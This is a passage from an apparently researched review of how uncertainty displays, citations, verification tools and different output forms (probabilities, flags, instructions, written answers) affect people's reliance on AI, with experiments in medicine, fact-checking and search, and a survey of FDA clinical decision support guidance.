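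The step-level display left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People with this display opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants inspected the diagram instead of checking outside sources. This is a reasonable way to save effort only if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and they may not be, because they came from the same model that made the mistakes.

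None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right. A warning to check may therefore not help people who can't judge what they find.

The experiment also can't show that the level of detail caused the differences. The word-level display used word probabilities, while the other two used the model's own statements, and a diagram of arguments gives readers more to think about than a coloured bar. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by saying that each level needs its own method and display in practice. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing between existing designs, but a word-level display based on likely errors might have different effects, as one did for the programmers.

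### What people think "confidence" means

A designer who chooses a single score for the whole answer still has to make its meaning clear. In March 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), for *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, pictures of answers with confidence labels and percentages. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. If a chatbot were "85% confident" in advice with ten statements, they might understand any of the following:

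- the advice has an 85% chance of being right
- about 85% of the advice is right
- 85% of the advice comes from the cited source
- the chatbot has already checked the advice

Only the first interpretation matches the usual technical meaning, and even that one does not specify whether a single wrong statement makes the advice wrong. Someone who believes the last interpretation has little reason to check anything.

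The researchers then ran an experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and some were wrong. Most screenshots also showed a percentage (85% or 30%), a confidence label, sources, or sources with words that expressed confidence or doubt. These additions didn't depend on whether the answer was right.

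Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by the same amount. Initial trust was slightly higher with confidence labels or sources than with percentages, but these displays often did no better than no display. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust rose by an average of 0.5 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 when it was wrong, with a somewhat larger fall if the display had shown high confidence.

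With so many participants, the experiment could detect very small effects, but it measured attitudes rather than reliance. Participants rated a screenshot of a question they hadn't asked, and they didn't water a plant, take a drug or decide whether to open a source. The ratings therefore don't show whether a label that hardly changes them would stop someone from taking a dangerous dose. Warren and colleagues also ran a survey alongside the experiment, in which asking the AI for a confidence level was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

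### Explaining why a model is uncertain

Several interviewees wanted to know what a confidence score was based on. A patient can't tell from a percentage or a hedge whether the AI is unsure because the photograph is blurred or because two medical websites disagree. The patient needs a new photograph in the first case and a doctor's opinion in the second.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a method for cases where a model judges a claim against several documents. CLUE finds the passages whose agreement or conflict most affects the model's certainty, then has the model explain their effect in words. For example, the model might explain that two documents support the claim but a third contradicts it. Human raters found these explanations more helpful and informative than those the model gave when simply asked to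 explain its uncertainty.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation with 208 people. Participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict and a certainty percentage from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents that the AI had used. In a trial run, people had been asked to judge whether a claim was true, and they concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants in the main study to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research instead.

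Warren, Shklovski and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful than explanations of the verdict, and to reduce over-reliance. Their main finding was that participants in all three groups overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information. Participants also found explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or highly certain, which is when they least needed a warning. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Like the step-level diagram, an explanation may therefore replace some checking.

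Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The participants in *Show me the evidence* read explanations that the researchers had checked and lightly edited, a safeguard that an automatic system would lack.

### Whether warnings make people reject right answers

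The main objection to all these displays is that a warning may reduce reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* cites one experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced both. People who saw the whole-answer bar also agreed with right answers less often than people who were shown no uncertainty (77% and 83%), but they agreed with wrong answers slightly more often (55% and 52%). These differences may be due to chance.

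The first-person hedges are evidence against the objection. The AI in that experiment was right on half of the yes-or-no questions, so people who rejected more of its answers at random would have lost as many right answers as they gained. Accuracy rose among people who saw the hedges, so the extra answers they rejected must have been mainly wrong. Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain to less over-reliance, and people more often reported searching the web when an answer had a first-person hedge. The two experiments used similar medical questions, but when the AI showed no uncertainty, people agreed with it 67% of the time in the later experiment and 81% in the earlier one, so the later one had less over-reliance to correct.

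The result for hedges may not carry over to more accurate systems. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and randomly placed hedges make a reader reject ten more of its answers, the reader can expect to lose nine right answers and avoid one wrong one. Hedging the least certain answers works better, but the benefit still depends on whether the reader rejects those answers or checks them. If the system hedges 20 answers, including eight of the ten wrong ones, a reader who rejects all 20 avoids eight errors but loses 12 right answers. A reader who checks all 20, and can recognise the truth, corrects the eight errors and keeps the 12 right answers. In both cases, the reader still accepts the two wrong answers that have no hedge.

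## Sources, evidence and the cost of checking

In the previous example, a reader who checked every hedged answer did better than one who rejected them all. That comparison didn't include the time checking takes, which matters when a reader has many answers to get through.

### When a check is worth making

Checking an answer pays when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

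Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error wastes 50 minutes. Checking then saves an expected 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 minutes, so a two-minute check is worthwhile and a ten-minute check isn't. Someone who skips the ten-minute check isn't being careless, even though they will accept every wrong answer.

A designer can change this calculation by making the check easier. A link that opens a long report at the relevant sentence, instead of on its title page, might cut a check from ten minutes to two.

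The interface can also direct readers to the claims most worth checking. Suppose an AI makes ten claims about a drug, and each takes two minutes to check. Nine are background. Each of these has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an error would lose the reader 5 minutes. The tenth is the dose, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error there would mean a loss equivalent to 100 minutes. A check again finds 80% of errors.

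| What the reader checks | Cost (minutes) | Expected loss avoided (minutes) | Net gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten statements | 20 | 17.8 | −2.2 |
| Only the dose | 2 | 16 | 14 |

Here, checking everything is slightly worse than checking nothing, so telling readers to verify the whole answer would be bad advice. But the calculation depends on the reader knowing roughly how likely each statement is to be wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers are poor at judging this from the text.

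### Two effects of a citation

A citation makes an answer easier to check because the reader doesn't have to search for a source. It can also make the answer look credible to someone who never opens the source. When the answer is wrong, reading the source should make people rely on the answer less, but seeing only the link may make them rely on it more.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) measured how links affect trust in an experiment with 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Participants rated nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. The questions included whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. Trust was the average of five ratings, such as accuracy and completeness, on a seven-point scale.

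Adding links to the same text raised trust by 0.09 points. For seven of the questions, the researchers also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Participants trusted these answers 0.02 points less than answers with valid links, and the difference was not significant.

Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. The finding is sound, but the increase is small, and the other links in each answer worked. Like the chatbot experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues, their study measured ratings instead of what people did with the answers.

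Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page, mostly during the first three questions. The extra time didn't help them notice bad links. Those whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer about as much as the others trusted theirs. Li and Aral also report that people who trusted AI more spent less time evaluating its answers, but each extra point of trust went with only 1.1 seconds less on the page, and trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time.

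### Sources, explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both what people did with an AI answer and how they rated it. In an August 2024 experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw an AI answer to each question, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation by GPT-4o, some with three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, some with both and some with neither. The linked sources were all real and mostly accurate.

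The last two columns of the table show how often people would be right with an AI that is right 50% or 90% of the time. The 90% figures assume that people would respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Right answers, 50% accurate AI | Right answers, 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
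| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to accept both. Adding an explanation also removed most of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers. But showing sources without an explanation gives the best results only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, people would reject more right answers than wrong ones for lack of an explanation.

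Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and their rate was 64%. People may check more when a researcher is watching, so think-aloud studies could overstate how often people check in private.

When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Opening a source therefore helped less than the 80% detection rate in the earlier example would suggest. When the AI was right, participants who opened a source were correct 82% of the time, compared with 75% for those who didn't. Checking can therefore also stop someone from rejecting a right answer, a benefit the checking formula leaves out.

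Overall, people who opened a source spent about one minute longer on the question and were right 11 percentage points more often. If opening the source caused the whole difference, it would save time on average whenever a wrong answer wasted more than about nine and a half minutes. This estimate is rough because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

People also seem to find sources credible without reading them. Participants were more confident in their final answers when they saw sources, even if the AI was wrong (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 when they saw neither sources nor an explanation). In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against the AI because it gave no sources. Part of the effect may therefore come from the contrast between answers with and without sources, and that contrast would disappear in a product that always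 shows sources.

Unread links did not clearly make people accept more wrong answers. Participants who did not open the links accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 80% when there were no links. But participants chose whether to click, so this comparison can't rule out that unread links increase acceptance of wrong answers.

Readers can spot some errors without opening a source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions weren't assigned at random and affected only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Still, most people accepted the answer even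 though comparing two numbers in the same paragraph takes seconds. Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight contradictions, which would make this check even easier.

### A button that checks the answer

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article, describes an experiment in which people could check an answer by pressing a button. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people a chatbot that they presented as a new health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the false answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

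The researchers compared four versions of the chatbot. The first had no verification feature, and the second showed a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The third had a button people could press to see whether evidence supported the answer, and the fourth made them press it before continuing.

The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of people pressed the button when it was optional.

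Some people who pressed the optional button may already have been suspicious. The compulsory button is a better test of what checking does, because both sceptical and trusting people had to press it. But every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether checking also helps people trust true answers. The share who checked may also be unusually high, since participants thought they were helping to test a new product and had only one answer to check, while someone who uses a chatbot regularly might have twenty a day.

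### Connecting each claim to its evidence

A reader who is given a link still has to find the passage that supports a particular claim. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does this matching for questions about scientific papers. The interface splits the AI's answer and the papers into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims the papers support. It also lists relevant claims in the papers that the answer left out, since readers rarely notice omissions.

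The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars exploration, and could question a chatbot about the papers. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, where clicking a sentence in the chatbot's answer brought up the source passage.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
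|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft left unedited (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and ease of use were significantly lower with PaperTrail, but participants edited the drafts about as much as before. In terms of the checking formula, PaperTrail may have raised people's estimate of the chance of error without making checks easy enough for them to act on it. The researchers suggested that participants spend about 20 minutes on each task, and participants complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen. One wrote that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more.

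The design may also have hidden a change in reliance. PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, but the researchers measured edits to a separate draft, where nothing was marked. They used a measure based on edit distance, which gives little weight to small but important corrections. The study had only 26 participants, whose editing varied widely, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

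Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a much simpler display called provenance density. A panel beside the text shows how many of its claims have been verified, for example "5/5", and names some sources. 81 people each read three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated how factual each one was from 0 to 10. Some texts were true, and others contained made-up details such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Each person saw one text with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the panel.

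| Display | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Provenance-density panel | 3.93 | 8.08 |

The panel produced a gap of 4.15 points between true and false texts. However, the researchers already knew which texts were true and set the panel to match, without using software to verify the claims. Participants could therefore get the right answer by reading the panel and ignoring the text. The result shows that people believe such a panel, and how much it could help if it were always correct. The size of that benefit is uncertain because the false text with the panel was always about matcha, while the false texts without a label were about silk or matcha.

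Evidence is easiest to check when the reader can already see it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for the first answers.

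Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one AI agreed with the team's answer at 95% confidence and another disagreed at 80%. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was right, because its explanation referred to the wording of the question.

This is a correlation, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge. The AI systems wrote their own explanations, and the explanations that cited clues may have been better in other ways or been written for easier questions. Players also chose explanations partly for superficial features, such as quotation marks, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Explanations were the main reason for only 4% of teams' answer changes. Teams more often changed an answer because the two AIs agreed with each other.

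### When the evidence display is wrong

One answer in Li and Aral's experiment happened to be wrong and to cite a source that didn't fit the question. Asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI listed higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Participants who saw the links still trusted this answer significantly more than those who saw the same text without them. Links had a significant effect on only three of the nine questions, so this result may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that the mismatched source made people more cautious.

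A panel that reports claims as verified could do more harm than a bad link, because it seems to have done the reader's checking already. Zhang and colleagues didn't show participants any incorrect panels, but they did build a working version and test it separately:

1. A language model splits an answer into claims, and the software searches the web for each one.
2. Each search result gets a score for the reputation of the website, multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's names that appear in the result. If a trusted site mentions half the names, it scores 1 × 0.5³, or 0.125.
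3. The software combines these scores into a number between 0 and 1.
4. It lowers that number if the model contradicts itself when asked the same question five times.

In a test on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model labelled false, a true answer scored higher than a false one about 54% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the search results alone did no better than that. One reason is that popular misconceptions appear on many websites. The scoring also matches names without checking whether the page agrees with the claim, so a page that denies a claim can count as support for it.

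If readers rated texts entirely by the panel, and the panel were no better than chance, they would give true and false texts the same average rating. They would be no better at telling the two apart than without the panel, but they would hold more extreme opinions about each text.

PaperTrail's software makes mistakes too. In one test, it found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in biomedical abstracts. A relevant claim that the software misses can't appear in the list of omissions, so a short list doesn't prove that an answer is complete.

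An unreliable display also leads readers to check the wrong claims. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, ten of them false. As in the first example, checking a claim takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes 50 minutes. The display marks 20 claims as unsupported, and the reader checks only those.

| What the reader checks | False claims among them | Cost (minutes) | Expected loss avoided (minutes) | Net gain (minutes) |
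|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims, with no display | 10 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 20 claims marked by a good display | 8 | 40 | 320 | 280 |
| 20 claims marked at random | 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

The good display saves the reader time even though it misses two false claims and wrongly marks 12 true ones. The random display is worse for the reader than no display, because eight false claims are among the 80 that seem safe.

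Readers can't tell from the markings alone which kind of display they have, but they can test a few claims if the interface links each supported claim to its source passage. Checking ten of the 80 unmarked claims would find at least one error about 57% of the time with the random display and about 18% of the time with the good one. Readers can't do this test with a panel that shows only "80/100 verified", because it doesn't show which claims were counted.

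## The same task with different forms of output

Comparing gains in accuracy across separate experiments doesn't show a designer whether a probability, a ranked list or a written answer is better when the cases, the people and the AI all differ. The result can also depend on how the gain is measured. Suppose that in one study people are right 60% of the time alone, the AI is right 90% of the time, and a ranked list raises people's accuracy to 70%. In another, people are right 80% of the time alone, the AI is right 84% of the time, and a probability raises people's accuracy to 82%. The list added ten percentage points and the probability added two, but the probability closed half the gap between people and the AI, while the list closed a third.

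Real studies differ in the same ways. One study in the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* had people classify 35 images alone and then 35 new ones with AI, under a 45-second time limit. In another, from Chile, dermatologists interviewed 281 patients by video and looked at photographs the patients had taken.

To compare forms of output, researchers have to keep the task and the AI the same and change only what people see. Two studies may not be comparable even if they share a website and a pool of images. The 2020 experiment described next and the more recent reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* used the same online platform and the same 1,511 test images. But ordinary moles made up about 14% of the images in the 2020 experiment and 30% in the more recent study, and AI helps more with some diagnoses than with others.

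### Seven probabilities, one probability or similar images

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Most were dermatologists or dermatology trainees. They answered alone, then saw one of four kinds of help and answered again. Three kinds came from the same neural network:

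- its probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- photographs of similar lesions with known diagnoses, four for each of the seven

The fourth kind showed how often people in an earlier study had chosen each diagnosis.

Seeing the network's seven probabilities raised participants' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the percentages from the earlier study also helped. The malignancy probability and the similar images did not improve accuracy. The network's top answer was 77.7% accurate, averaged equally over the seven diagnoses, so participants who saw the seven probabilities did about as well as if they had copied that answer.

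The probability of malignancy probably failed to help because doctors had to choose among seven diagnoses, and it didn't show which of the three malignant ones was most likely. If the network gives melanoma 50%, basal cell carcinoma 30% and the third malignant category 4%, the doctor sees only "84% malignant". A doctor who has mistaken a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma might even take the 84% as confirmation.

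When shown the similar images, participants had to work out a diagnosis from resemblance. They took 16.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 seconds for the seven probabilities, and enlarged fewer images as the test went on.

Tschandl and colleagues suggest that a malignancy probability would suit a decision about whether to take a biopsy, but they did not test this. In a smaller study, they showed 11 doctors the seven probabilities for lesions the doctors had already treated, and asked them to reconsider their decisions. The doctors switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in seven of 45 decisions about benign lesions. The seven probabilities may therefore help with biopsy decisions too, although no group saw the malignancy probability for comparison.

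Less experienced participants tended to gain more from the seven probabilities, though the correlation was weak. Beginners changed 26% of their diagnoses, compared with 15% for experts. Experts gained about 13 percentage points when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, so the figures for unsure and confident experts depend on speed being a good sign of confidence.

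Participants used the seven probabilities partly as a ranked list. Those who changed their diagnosis almost always switched to the network's top answer. Participants who disagreed with the network and kept their own diagnosis had usually picked one it ranked second or third.

The researchers then made the AI faulty by rearranging its probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Among 155 participants, the median change was a gain of 9.5 points with the normal AI and a loss of 6.3 points with the faulty one. Every experience group was vulnerable, including experts. The researchers tested faulty advice only as a set of seven probabilities. The other forms might have done less damage, because people made so little use of them.

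### An instruction or a flag

The same explanation may apply to an experiment on biased advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

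The advice came from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat all groups alike. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag when the model had detected a risk of violence. The flag appeared whenever the instruction would have been to call the police, but not when it would have been to send medical help.

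The table shows the odds of calling the police for an African-American man compared with a white man, and for a Muslim man compared with one whose religion the summary didn't mention. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Participants | Man described as | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
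| Others | African-American | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others | Muslim | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the biased instructions produced significant differences. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, odds 1.54 times as high would mean they called the police for 40% of African-American men.

A model's bias affects decisions only if people act on its output. When the biased model told clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it didn't. When it only flagged a risk of violence, it had no detectable effect on their decisions. An instruction specifies what to do, whereas someone who sees a flag still has to judge whether the man sounds violent.

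Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave people room to correct a model's mistakes, but people may have ignored the flags. Participants who weren't clinicians did not significantly follow flags from the unbiased model either, and people who ignore a good model lose its help. Clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags to some extent, which suggests they were more selective. The study measured bias, not accuracy, so it can't show whether flags led to better decisions overall. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that the difference between instructions and flags is statistically clear for religion but not for race.

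A flag or risk score can also become an instruction if an organisation attaches a fixed action to it. Adam and colleagues note that some courts have done this with risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

### Search results or a written answer

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared a list of web links with a written answer. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 90 Americans to choose, five times, which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine and others a tool based on GPT-3.5. For the last choice, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong.

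| Measure | Search results | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choices, four routine questions | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, misleading question | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

On the misleading question, all 51 people with the GPT-3.5 tool made choices that matched its answers, which were wrong for 27 of them and right for the other 24. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got accurate replies, while 23 of the 30 who asked only one got a wrong answer. Even so, people with written answers rated their results as reliable as the search group rated theirs.

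Written answers can still be worth using. If one question in ten is misleading and the two tools are equally accurate on the rest, written answers would save 180 minutes over 100 choices but lead to 4.6 more mistakes. They would be worthwhile if a person would spend less than about 39 minutes to avoid a mistake, which may be true when choosing a film but not when buying a car.

This comparison doesn't isolate the form of the output, because the two tools also had different information. The search engine linked to web pages, while GPT-3.5 generated answers from its training alone. A newer tool that searches the web might make fewer such mistakes. In NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, 1,503 Americans were assigned to use ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or theme park, and could also visit other websites. This is closer to ordinary shopping, but it doesn't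 isolate the form either, because people in the ChatGPT group could have relied on a web page.

A second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues changed only the colouring of the text. They had 120 people make three choices with GPT-3, an older model whose word probabilities are available. One group saw plain text, another saw measurements highlighted in red if the model gave them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements highlighted in green. On the misleading question, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask the model again. Accuracy on the routine questions was similar in all three groups.

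By contrast, Villavicencio and colleagues found that shading improbable words in medical answers did not improve accuracy. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements, where a low probability is less likely to result from there being several ways to phrase the answer. They also gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task. Errors were therefore mostly shown in red, and asking again produced the right figures. Even under these favourable conditions, more than 40% of people who saw the highlighting chose the wrong car.

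### Matching the form to the decision

The experiments suggest starting with the decision a person has to make and asking what work each form leaves them.

| Form | What the user has to do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Label or instruction | Accept or reject it | One action is clearly best, and errors are rare or easy to spot |
| Flag | Judge how serious the warning is and what to do about it | The user can assess the case independently |
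| One probability | Compare it with a threshold | The decision is yes or no, and the user knows how bad each mistake would be |
| Probability for each option | Weigh the options and add any new evidence | There are few options and the probabilities are reliable |
| Ranked list or prediction set | Compare the candidates and consider whether all are wrong | There are many possible answers, and the user can recognise the right one |
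| Similar cases | Judge how closely they match | The user has the skill and time to compare them |
| Written answer | Find the claims that matter and check them | The question is open-ended, and the claims are easy to check or mistakes are cheap |

No experiment described here compared all seven forms on one task, so parts of the table are based on reasoning about what each form leaves out. A system can also combine forms. For example, a dermatology tool could show the probabilities of seven diagnoses, with the total probability of malignancy underneath. A doctor could use the individual probabilities to name the lesion and the total to decide whether to do a biopsy.

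Users' preferences are a poor guide to which form of output to use. People in the car experiment preferred the tool that misled many of them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 possible photo labels, participants said they would pay about the same for the display they had used, whether it showed single answers, top-10 lists or prediction sets, although the displays differed in how much they helped.

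### Design advice and medical rules

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of its People + AI Guidebook, also tells designers to start with the action the output should inform. It calls percentages risky because they assume users understand probability, and advises leaving out confidence levels that wouldn't affect a decision. For example, few users would know what to do differently at 87% than at 85.8%.

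For categories such as "high" and "low", the guidebook recommends telling users what to do in each case. But this turns a description into an instruction, and in the crisis-line experiment instructions led people to follow a biased model. The guidebook also says that showing several alternatives prompts people to use their own judgement. The skin-lesion experiment only partly supports this, since nearly everyone who changed their diagnosis moved to the top answer.

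Google PAIR recommends testing displays with users, but its sample questions are about how much people trust a recommendation or how satisfied they are with an explanation. Answers to such questions would not have revealed the errors in the car experiment. Testers should also include cases where the AI is wrong and record what people decide.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes between forms of output in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) to explain which software for health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. According to Chen (2026), the current version of 29 January replaced one issued on 6 January.

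The FDA's 2022 guidance favoured lists. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidance denied the exemption to software that gave a single specific recommendation, which seemed to force developers to always list options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* adds that the new text drops the 2022 exclusion of risk scores and probabilities, and includes a risk score among its examples of software that could receive the same leniency. The boundary is still unclear because both versions say that a "specific" output or directive does not qualify, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out.

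Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. A program that analyses photographs of moles therefore doesn't qualify, whether it gives a label, a probability or a list.

According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the exemption also requires that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Listing options doesn't always prevent such reliance, since the faulty AI misled even experts who could see probabilities for all seven diagnoses. People also may not review the evidence when they can, since most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a source.

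## Interfaces that let users rely by degrees

Even when an output takes a suitable form, users still have to decide how far to rely on it. An interface lets people *rely by degrees* if they can adopt part of an output, choose how much weight to give it, ask for more information before deciding, or delegate more or fewer cases as they gain experience. Some of these options help people judge when to rely on the AI. Others only make people rely on it less, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

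### Adjusting a forecast

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its forecasts. In three studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, with an incentive to be accurate. According to the abstract, they were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could change its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This preference held even when they could make only very limited changes.

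Tightly restricting how far users can adjust an algorithm's forecasts limits the harm they can do. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 20 points on average and the algorithm's by 10. If half of them use the algorithm's forecasts unchanged and the rest use their own, the average error is 15. If people may adjust the algorithm's forecasts by up to two points, the average error of those who accept the algorithm is at most 12. If 80% now accept it, the overall average error is at most 13.6. Allowing these adjustments is certain to reduce the average error if more than 62.5% accept.

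With adjustments limited to ten points, users could bring the algorithm's average error back up to 20. Letting users adjust forecasts also helps only when the algorithm is better than they are. Being able to change a forecast slightly may make people just as willing to accept a bad algorithm as a good one.

### Choosing which errors to risk

A sensitivity slider would let the user move the decision threshold behind a label such as "benign". Suppose a system screens 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas.

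| Slider setting | Melanomas flagged | Melanomas missed | Harmless lesions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a risk above 50% | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Flag a risk above 10% | 45 | 5 | 120 |

The lower threshold finds 15 more melanomas and causes 100 more false alarms. It is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The slider doesn't make the system better at telling melanomas from moles, so users need to see both counts to choose a setting sensibly. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had a wide range of thresholds, which suggests that users may also choose very different settings. Two doctors could then get different flags for the same X-ray.

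### Steering a search

Similar past cases can help a doctor only if they are similar in the way that matters for the diagnosis. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built a search tool for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. A neural network converts each image into 128 numbers, which act as coordinates, so images that look alike are close together. The tool displays the past cases nearest to the new image, along with their diagnoses. Pathologists can then refine the search in three ways:

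- crop the image, to search for one region only
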